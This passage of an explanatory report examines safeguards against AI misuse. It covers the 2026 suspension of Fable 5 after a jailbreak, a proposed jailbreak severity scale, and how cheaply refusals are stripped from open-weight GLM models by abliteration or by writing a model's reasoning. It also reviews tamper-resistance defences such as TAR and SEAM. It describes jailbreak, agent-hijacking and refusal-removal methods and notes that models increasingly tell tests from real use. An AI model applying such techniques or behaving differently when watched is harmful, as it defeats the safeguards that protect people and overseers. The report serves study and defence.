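It is hard to say how much misuse account-level monitoring prevents in practice. Researchers constructed or simulated the traffic in all these experiments. Sun and colleagues point out that public datasets don't show which accounts belong together or who combines the answers. Operators have better records, but they can count only the misuse they detect. A fall in bans could mean that fewer people are attacking the service or that more attackers are going undetected.

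### Keeping logs and vetting customers

Searching for patterns requires keeping the requests of customers, nearly all of whom are honest. These requests may include unpublished code, medical questions or legal documents. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* acknowledges that keeping customers' data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Stored data can leak, and courts can demand it. Deleting data sooner reduces these risks but leaves less evidence of a slow attack.

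Identity checks raise similar privacy concerns, but they can provide information that a request doesn't contain. A security firm that a bank has hired to test its defences may ask for the same help as a criminal who wants to rob it. Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, lower-risk work of the same kind, and benign tasks such as debugging. The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which professionals break into a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic expects to block such work on Fable 5, even for honest professionals, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

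Vetting can also go wrong. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 12 launch partners access to Mythos models in April, followed by about 40 more American software companies. The US government later approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm's access when the government asked.

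Vetting users also protects a model only if their accounts are secure. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that in April outsiders gained access to the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. They didn't need a jailbreak because the version they accessed had few safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public version of the same technology, on June 9, 2026, and a much larger dispute over it arose that month. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times before the launch and met no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

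Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week and found a way round its safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

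On the afternoon of June 12 the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. It could do this because it held the weights and nobody else had a copy that would keep running.

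The government thought the danger was serious. According to a Reuters account in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks argued a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

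Other officials objected to how Anthropic had responded. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official also said the order covered only Anthropic because other companies' models had not reached the level of Mythos. In July S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, had told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and not on a phone call.

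Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its June 12 statement, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were simple and already known, and other public models could find them without a bypass. The company argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

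Later tests by Anthropic supported this account. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

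Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic was judging the marginal risk, meaning the risk the technique added beyond what existing models and tools already allowed. The government was also worried that a wider bypass might release the abilities behind the safeguards. On marginal risk, the public evidence favours Anthropic. It named the models that matched Fable 5 in its tests, while none of the officials quoted in these reports gave an example of the bypass producing something that weaker models couldn't.

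Outsiders have a harder time judging whether the technique could have led to a more dangerous one. The government had published neither the order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) appeared. Kessler later said that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre tested the original and repaired safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

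The repair was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The figure of 99% applies to one known technique, and says little about how well the classifier would resist a new one. Even for a known technique, the remaining 1% could matter if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose, again hypothetically, that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through, independently of the others, and that the operator closes an account after k blocked attempts. By the repeated-attempts formula, the chance of success before closure is

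1 − 0.99^k.

With a limit of 50 blocks this is about 39%, and with a limit of five it is about 5%. So a filter that stops nearly everything is much more useful when the operator also acts on what it stops. The danger was probably smaller than this in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The group had more than 100 members, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to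 impose the licence requirement again.

Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks, far longer than the 24-hour repair cycle in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical safety case. Negotiations took up much of that time, so we can't tell from the delay how quickly Anthropic could have trained a new classifier. An operator can also often repair a filter while the model stays available. Whether it should keep the model available depends on how much harm the jailbreak could cause before the repair is finished, and in June Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure that.

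### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four questions:

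- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker obtain the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow technique revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair was likely soon. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms their severity.

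A jailbreak's score can change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored highly, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it. A score can therefore fall because a dangerous ability has become widely available, even though the model's safeguards have not improved.

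A jailbreak's score should arguably also depend on the operator's monitoring. Anthropic's proposal scores a jailbreak lower on ease of weaponisation if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. But a program can retry thousands of times with little human effort, so needing many retries is a real obstacle only if the operator notices them and closes the accounts. The same technique could therefore be more serious on a service with weak monitoring.

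The scale might not have settled the dispute in June. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique provided no capability gain and would have been rated CJS-0. Officials who doubted that account, or who worried about what a similar technique might release next, could have disputed the capability-gain score and therefore the rating. With an agreed scale, they would at least have known to test whether other available models could do the same task.

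## What remains when anyone can download and alter the model?

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't close their account, train a new classifier to stop them or take the model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, which the downloader can change. Some of the best recent evidence on how much these safeguards protect against misuse comes from GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) released in June and August 2026.

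### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A language model learns most of what it knows from an enormous amount of text, usually before it is trained to refuse anything. Its knowledge of viruses or software bugs is spread across many weights, and the same weights help it with ordinary biology and programming. Refusal training is much shorter and mostly teaches the model to recognise certain requests and respond to them differently. It leaves the knowledge needed for a harmful answer largely in place.

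Refusing is much simpler than answering. A detailed answer about virology draws on many facts, but deciding whether to give it is close to a yes-or-no choice. Park and colleagues found that activations along one direction strongly predicted whether a jailbreak would work, which suggests that models represent this choice quite compactly. Someone with the weights can suppress refusal through further training or by changing the model's internal activations, while keeping most of the model's abilities. Editing the weights to remove refusal is usually called abliteration.

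Developers who try to remove the knowledge instead have the harder job, because they have to damage many weights without harming the abilities that share them. In the experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering restored most of the biology that a model had been trained to forget. The fine-tuning attacks seem far too brief to have taught the subject from scratch, so much of the knowledge was probably still there. (A model that never learned the material in the first place is a different case.)

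This account is simplified. A model may have several partly separate reasons for refusing, and altered models do still refuse sometimes.

### What removing refusals costs

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about those tests, gives the details. The work took about 2,200 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) and cost roughly $4,400. The model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2% and 12% afterwards. Its performance on science questions didn't fall.

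Anthropic estimates that a team experienced in this work would need only about 600 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,200. An eight-GPU server would take about three days, or eleven at the higher estimate, if the work divides evenly between the GPUs.

The fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 described earlier needed far less training. In these cases, removing refusals cost between almost nothing and a few thousand dollars.

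The loss of ability also seems small, though science questions are a narrow check. A more useful test would be whether the altered GLM-5.3 is still as good at long hacking tasks, where small errors can add up. The fine-tuning result from Nikolić and colleagues is consistent with Anthropic's. An attacker who alters the weights doesn't have to disguise each request, and so avoids most of the jailbreak tax.

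This is more than FAR.AI's estimates for finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and less than its minimum for Claude Fable 5. But an altered model keeps working for as long as its owner keeps the file, while a jailbreak for a hosted model may stop working as soon as the operator notices it. The alteration can also cover every topic at once, while FAR.AI required each jailbreak to work in only a single area, such as explosives.

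Most attackers don't need to alter the model themselves. Once one person shares an altered version, everyone else pays only to run it. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

Attackers still have to pay to run the model. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop and needs data-centre hardware. Anthropic's figures imply a price of about $2 per GPU-hour, so if eight chips were enough, renting them would cost about $16 an hour. At that rate, 75 hours of use would cost about $1,200, which matches the lower estimate for removing the model's refusals. An organised criminal group could easily pay this, but it would be a real obstacle for a bored teenager.

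### How GLM-5.2 responds to prompts alone

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tested Fable 5's repaired safeguards, also tested an unaltered GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), completed on July 8, covers attacks that use only prompts. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so any filters on Z.ai's service did not affect the results.

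One test used 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The testers made each request plainly, and then again using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, which is consistent with the research on the jailbreak tax.

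GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when the testers gave it hacking work without a stated malicious purpose. It didn't refuse once in ten tasks, each of which allowed up to 300 turns. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to build working exploits for known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser.

Ten tasks from one benchmark are a small sample. If we treat them as independent, a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. Defenders also build exploits, for example to find out how urgently a flaw needs fixing, so a model that helps isn't necessarily malfunctioning. The result mainly shows that GLM-5.2's refusals depend on how malicious a request looks, and an attacker has no reason to make theirs look malicious.

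The comparison with American models doesn't isolate the effect of training. CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their operators' safeguards switched on, including any subject-specific classifiers. It tested GLM-5.2 and two other Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without added safeguards. This fairly represents what an attacker would face with each model, but in the terms of the four-case table near the beginning, it compares closed models with their operators' protections on to open models with those protections off.

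The problem is probably greatest in biology, where American companies have put particular effort into their filters. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. Some of the gap with the American models may come from better refusal training. Some of it must surely come from classifiers, and without a test of the American models with their classifiers off, we can't tell how much. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models is easier to interpret, because none of them had filters. (The biology test measured how often and how fully the models answered, and didn't check whether the answers were correct.)

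CAISI calls its results a "lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model, because people who run it themselves can also use abliteration and other methods that CAISI did not test. Even with prompts alone, misuse is probably easier than the results suggest. The testers picked one jailbreak for each model rather than the best one for each request, and all 30 jailbreaks were already public, so none of them adapted to GLM-5.2's answers.

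Some of the robustness in an open model's weights stays useful after release. In agent hijacking, a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against the person using it. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2 in CAISI's main test. It also seemed to resist an automated search for new attacks for longer than other open models did, though not for as long as the American models. The people running the model benefit from this protection, so they have no reason to remove it, whereas some of them will want to remove refusals, which restrict what they can do.

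### How much of the GLM-5.3 result comes from access?

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while "these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models". The range covers three techniques, which Anthropic tried 50 times each. Vonk's account shows that most of the comparison between the models isn't direct, because the techniques need different levels of access.

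| What the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complies | Claude through Anthropic's interface | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a prompt | 64% | Refused | Training, filters or both |
| Control of the model's reasoning text | 92% | Not possible | Access restriction |
| The weights | 100% | Not possible | Access restriction |

Only the prompt attack lets us compare how the two models respond to the same treatment. But Anthropic tested Claude with its safeguards on, so the refusals might have come from the model or from the safeguards. Running the same prompts on Claude with the classifiers off would help show which.

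Writing part of a model's reasoning for it doesn't require the weights, because a company could let customers do this with a model it hosts. Anthropic's interface doesn't allow it. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware controls all the text it processes, so nobody can prevent them from doing it.

The 100% figure shows that GLM-5.3 has little tamper resistance. Outsiders can't test whether Claude has more, because they don't have access to its weights. Anthropic already gives some evaluators versions of its models without harmlessness training, so a version of Claude that rarely refuses is clearly possible. If Claude's weights leaked, an attacker might well be able to remove its refusals as easily as GLM-5.3's.

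The percentages are rough estimates. With 50 independent trials, an observed rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 76%. The trials also took place in a simulated world, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognised the simulation might have helped more often because nobody could get hurt, or less often because someone might be checking, so the effect on the results is hard to predict.

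Anyone who downloads the model can also repeat the prompt attack without limit, so the chance of eventual success is higher than 64%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 87% after two attempts and 95% after three. For a single question, altering the weights may therefore add little to a decent prompt.

Altering the weights matters more in long tasks, where the model has many chances to refuse. A model with a 1% chance of refusing at each step would finish a 300-step task without refusing only about 5% of the time. The attacker could restart it or reword the instructions after each refusal, but a person or program would have to monitor it. An altered model that almost never refuses can work unattended, which is a major reason to use an agent.

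The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. Z.ai also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. That rule can work on Z.ai's own service, but once the weights are public, it can't stop anyone from using whatever abilities they contain. The safeguards added during the delay evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from removing the model's refusals.

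### A weaker model that always helps

Misuse also depends on what the model can do once it complies with a request. CAISI and Anthropic both tried to measure GLM-5.3's abilities, and CAISI published its assessment on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic's. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that these abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Anthropic's results make the gap look smaller. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic announced in April, did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

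Part of the disagreement comes from how the two organisations scored the results. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately. They also chose different models for comparison. CAISI used the best American score, which may have come from a newer model than Mythos Preview.

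Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. Their scores therefore describe what the models can do, and mostly leave out what an ordinary customer could get them to do. An attacker choosing between an altered GLM-5.3 and a stronger hosted model has to think about both. A simple estimate of what the attacker gets is

expected score ≈ share of tasks the model helps with × score when it helps.

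If the altered GLM-5.3 helps with every task, an attacker does better with the hosted model only by getting past its safeguards on a larger share of tasks than the altered model's score divided by the hosted model's score. The table shows this threshold, calculated from the published results.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | American model | Bypass rate at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, CAISI's count | 61.1% | 100% | 61% |
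| ExploitGym, CAISI's count | 9.4% | 44.4% | 21% |
| ExploitBench, Anthropic's count | 50 of 410 | 56 of 410 | 89% |
| Hijacking open-source programs, Anthropic's count | 4% | 6% | 67% |

On ExploitGym, where the American lead is largest, an attacker would do better with the hosted model than with an altered open one if they could get past the hosted model's safeguards on more than about a fifth of tasks. On Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, they would need to get past them on almost nine tenths of tasks. An imperfect filter can therefore make an altered open model more attractive than a better hosted one. Past some point, making a hosted model's safeguards stricter mostly changes which model attackers use.

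This calculation is crude because it leaves out retries, account bans and prices, and counts a refused task as worthless. It also doesn't show when ability matters most. If only the stronger model can do a job, even a small chance of getting past its safeguards is worth more to an attacker than unlimited use of the weaker model. Many attackers also can't choose freely between the models, because Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

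The gap in ability between open and closed models seems to be closing. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. That put it four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models released between January and September 2025. If the trend continues, an operator's safeguards will keep a cyber ability from attackers for only a few months before an open model offers something similar.

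In Anthropic's tests, one researcher spent less than an hour of their own time over a day directing GLM-5.3 against a copy of a popular browser. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the bugs to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working series of exploits, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Experts chose the targets and knew what to look for, so a novice might have got much less from the same models.

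### From technical ease to observed harm

All these results come from controlled tests. They show that removing GLM-5.3's refusals is cheap and that the model can build real exploits. There is far less evidence on whether criminals are doing much with altered copies.

Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared online quickly, which shows that people wanted them but not why. Security professionals may want a model that doesn't interrupt legitimate work, novelists may want one that will write violent scenes, and plenty of people are just curious. Even an exact count of downloads wouldn't show how many came from attackers, and it would leave out copies that people share privately or that criminals make for themselves.

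Many of the warnings about these models are forecasts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 makes advanced hacking abilities much cheaper, with running costs about half those of the closed models it rivals. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal hacking economy. An agent that helps with many tasks, from breaking into a network to spreading through it, could therefore change that economy more than a model that excels at finding bugs. This forecast is plausible, and if it is right, a model that criminals can run privately and without interruption would be valuable to them even if it weren't the most capable one.

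The evidence that attackers use AI in general is firmer. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses, which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. For scams, blackmail and similar crimes, they find well-documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. None of this evidence distinguishes between altered open models and hosted ones.

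This evidence also overrepresents hosted models because of where it comes from. Anthropic could uncover the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations because the attackers were using its service and it could compare their sessions. If the same people had run an altered GLM-5.3 on their own chips, Z.ai would have had no sessions to compare. Investigators might later find the model on a seized computer, but they usually couldn't tell from the malicious code which model had written it.

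There could therefore be many attacks even if few are traced. Suppose investigators trace 20% of the attacks that use hosted models and 1% of those that use altered open models. Ten traced cases involving hosted models would then suggest about 50 attacks, while a single traced case involving an altered model would suggest about 100. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But a lack of traced cases wouldn't justify assuming that hidden attacks are common.

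Companies that rent out AI chips could supply some of the missing evidence, because a model as large as GLM-5.3 needs hardware that few attackers own. These companies can check who a customer is and cut them off, much as the operator of a hosted model can. But they normally see how much computing a customer uses, not what the model writes, so a criminal's altered copy may look like any other workload.

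## Can protection be built into the weights?

Researchers have tried to make altered copies of open models less dangerous, either by designing models that become useless when altered or by keeping them from learning anything dangerous in the first place. Other research has the more modest goal of making unaltered models better at refusing hostile prompts.

### Training against hostile prompts

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and adjusts the weights until the attack stops working. In its full form, this means looking for the weights θ that minimise

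E[ max L(θ; a(x)) ], where the maximum runs over all attacks a in A.

Here x is a forbidden request, A is the set of attacks the developer wants the model to resist, a(x) is the form the request takes under attack a, and L is a penalty that is large when the model gives the forbidden help. Each round of training therefore includes a search for the attack that works best against the current weights.

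This search is fast for image classifiers but slow and unreliable for text, for the same reason that gradient attacks on text are. Developers therefore often train language models on a collection of existing attacks instead. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection doesn't generalise to new attacks. In research on images, only adversarial training that searched for new attacks during training gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack in A.

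Training on a model's internal representations is meant to protect it without requiring a list of attacks. Jailbreaks vary widely in wording, but the model presumably computes something similar each time it produces a given harmful answer. A 2024 method called circuit breaking trains the model to disrupt those computations. It pushes the activations for harmful text at right angles to their original direction, while holding the activations for harmless text in place. Latent adversarial training alters activations during training in ways that encourage bad behaviour, and teaches the model to behave well regardless.

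Developers can also train a model to reason about whether a request is safe before it answers. This could help it recognize a disguised harmful request, though the ability to reason at length also makes a jailbroken model more useful. The protection is weaker once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can write part of its reasoning, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3.

Nasr and colleagues released the best-known test of published defences in October 2025. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Nine of the defences work outside the model's weights, through system prompts, filters or hidden checks, so only the results for the other three are evidence about intrinsic robustness.

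Of those three defenses, only circuit breaking targets jailbreaks, and the adapted attack succeeded against it on 100% of requests. The others, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train a model to ignore instructions that a third party has planted in the text it reads. StruQ failed in every case tested. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones.

These results show that the defences fail against a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. They don't show how much the defences slow an attacker down, and Nasr and colleagues say they weren't trying to measure this.

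Refusal often depends on a few thousand of a model's neurons, the small computing units that make up its layers. Someone with the weights can disable these neurons with little effect on the model's other abilities. A newer defence, described in *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026), gradually switches off the same neurons during training, so the model has to learn to rely on other parts of itself to refuse. Across four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, this cut the success of some attacks by up to about 90% and largely preserved general abilities. It also helped against ordinary jailbreak prompts, which the training hadn't covered. In the same experiments, models trained to reason about safety still relied on a small group of neurons.

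The 90% figure is for the most favourable cases, and the history of the 12 earlier defences is a reason to wait for outside tests. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also exclude attackers who fine-tune the model, so their method could make refusal harder to cut out but no harder to remove by fine-tuning.

### Making harmful retraining slow or destructive

Tamper-resistant training is meant to deter attackers who retrain the model. Its developers accept that anyone can change the weights, so they try to make retraining too slow to be worthwhile or so damaging that the model becomes useless.

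Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training to changes in the weights. Their method, TAR, begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each round it simulates several retraining attacks, measures how harmful the model has become after each one, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attacks would achieve less. It minimises

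λ₁ · E[ H(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · R(θ).

H measures how far the attack has succeeded, R measures the loss of ordinary abilities, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. Without R, the method could succeed by filling the weights with noise.

The choice of H made a large difference. Training the model to maximise the attacker's error made the error rise sharply over the first few retraining steps, then quickly fall. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about its next word worked better, and eventually hindered the simulated attacker throughout retraining.

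TAR is meant to resist an attacker who has the weights, only enough computing power to fine-tune them for perhaps 500 steps, and doesn't use jailbreak prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of them unlike those in training, and reported resistance lasting hundreds of steps.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, try to make retraining backfire. Their method, SEAM, works on the gradients of the model's error. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small retraining step of size η on harmful examples changes the model's error on ordinary tasks by about

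−η (g_h · g_b).

If the gradients for harmful answers and ordinary tasks point in similar directions, a training step towards harmful answers also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model until these gradients oppose each other, so that each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. It also moves the model further from harmful answers to begin with, so the attacker has to take more of these damaging steps.

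Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, fine-tunes on harmful examples and can choose settings such as step size. They report that weak attacks leave the model harmless and strong ones make it collapse. But the formula describes only small steps near the starting weights. It can't guarantee that the gradients will still oppose each other after hundreds of steps, or that an attacker will use gradients at all.

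### What outside testers found

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless ones, and one alters its internal representations while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, the study tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. It graded harmfulness from 0 to 1, by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were.

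At least one attack pushed every model above 0.74. The choice of attack mattered little, since the best kind averaged 0.84 and plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, but smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

The limit on lost ability is important because an automated grader can still rate a broken model as harmful. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the knowledge test, down from 59%, so it would be of little use to an attacker.

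Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR. TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the original. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Much of the capability that TAR denied attackers was therefore also lost to honest users.

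Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attacker, who could take at most 64 steps and use only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A provider that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could impose similar limits. Such defences may therefore be more useful on a hosted model than on one that anyone can download, though their designers might hope for the opposite.

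TamperBench didn't cover SEAM, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested both SEAM and TAR with attacks that involve no retraining. One of these attacks, abliteration, removes refusal by editing the weights directly. The table shows its success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three lists of harmful requests.

| Requests | Attack | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
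|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| BeaverTails | Abliteration | 85% | 73% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 0% | 4% |
| AdvBench | Abliteration | 97% | 96% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 1% | 29% |
| HarmBench | Abliteration | 97% | 93% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the lists. TAR did better, but it is unclear by how much, because elsewhere the same paper reports that abliteration succeeded against TAR on 68% of AdvBench requests and 77% of HarmBench requests. The rates count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. This overstates the attack's success, but ten versions chosen in advance achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of the defended models, which may differ from the originals.

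These defences protect against attackers who change the model through gradient-based training. Abliteration edits the weights without such training, so SEAM's opposing gradients don't interfere with it, and the model already contains the information needed to answer. Kuo and colleagues propose including abliteration in the defensive training, but this lowered attack success rates by only 10% to 20%.

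### Why the reported figures disagree

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that designers of defences often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

Part of this gap comes from comparing examples with steps, since a step usually processes several examples at once. If each step uses 16 examples, 10,000 examples take 625 steps, which isn't far from what outsiders found. Treating the two as the same makes the designers look more overconfident than they were.

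The rest of the gap probably comes from how hard each side looks for a successful attack. Retraining has many settings, and a defence that holds at one step size may fail at another. Suppose that 5% of the reasonable combinations of settings break a defence. By the repeated-attempts formula, a designer who tries three at random has a 14% chance of finding one that breaks it, and an outsider who tries 40 has an 87% chance, so the two could reach opposite conclusions even if both report their results honestly.

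Designers also tend to test attacks that resemble the ones they trained against. An attacker can choose another kind, and needs only one that works. Casper and colleagues note that defences that survive a lot of retraining usually do considerable damage to the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in TamperBench.

### Hiding knowledge and never teaching it

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text a model learns from before it is taught to refuse, rather than try to hide or remove the knowledge after the model has learned it. An attacker then has to teach the model that knowledge.

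O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on filtered versions. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents from the final stage and put back those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

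The team measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered model on the remaining questions, but showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

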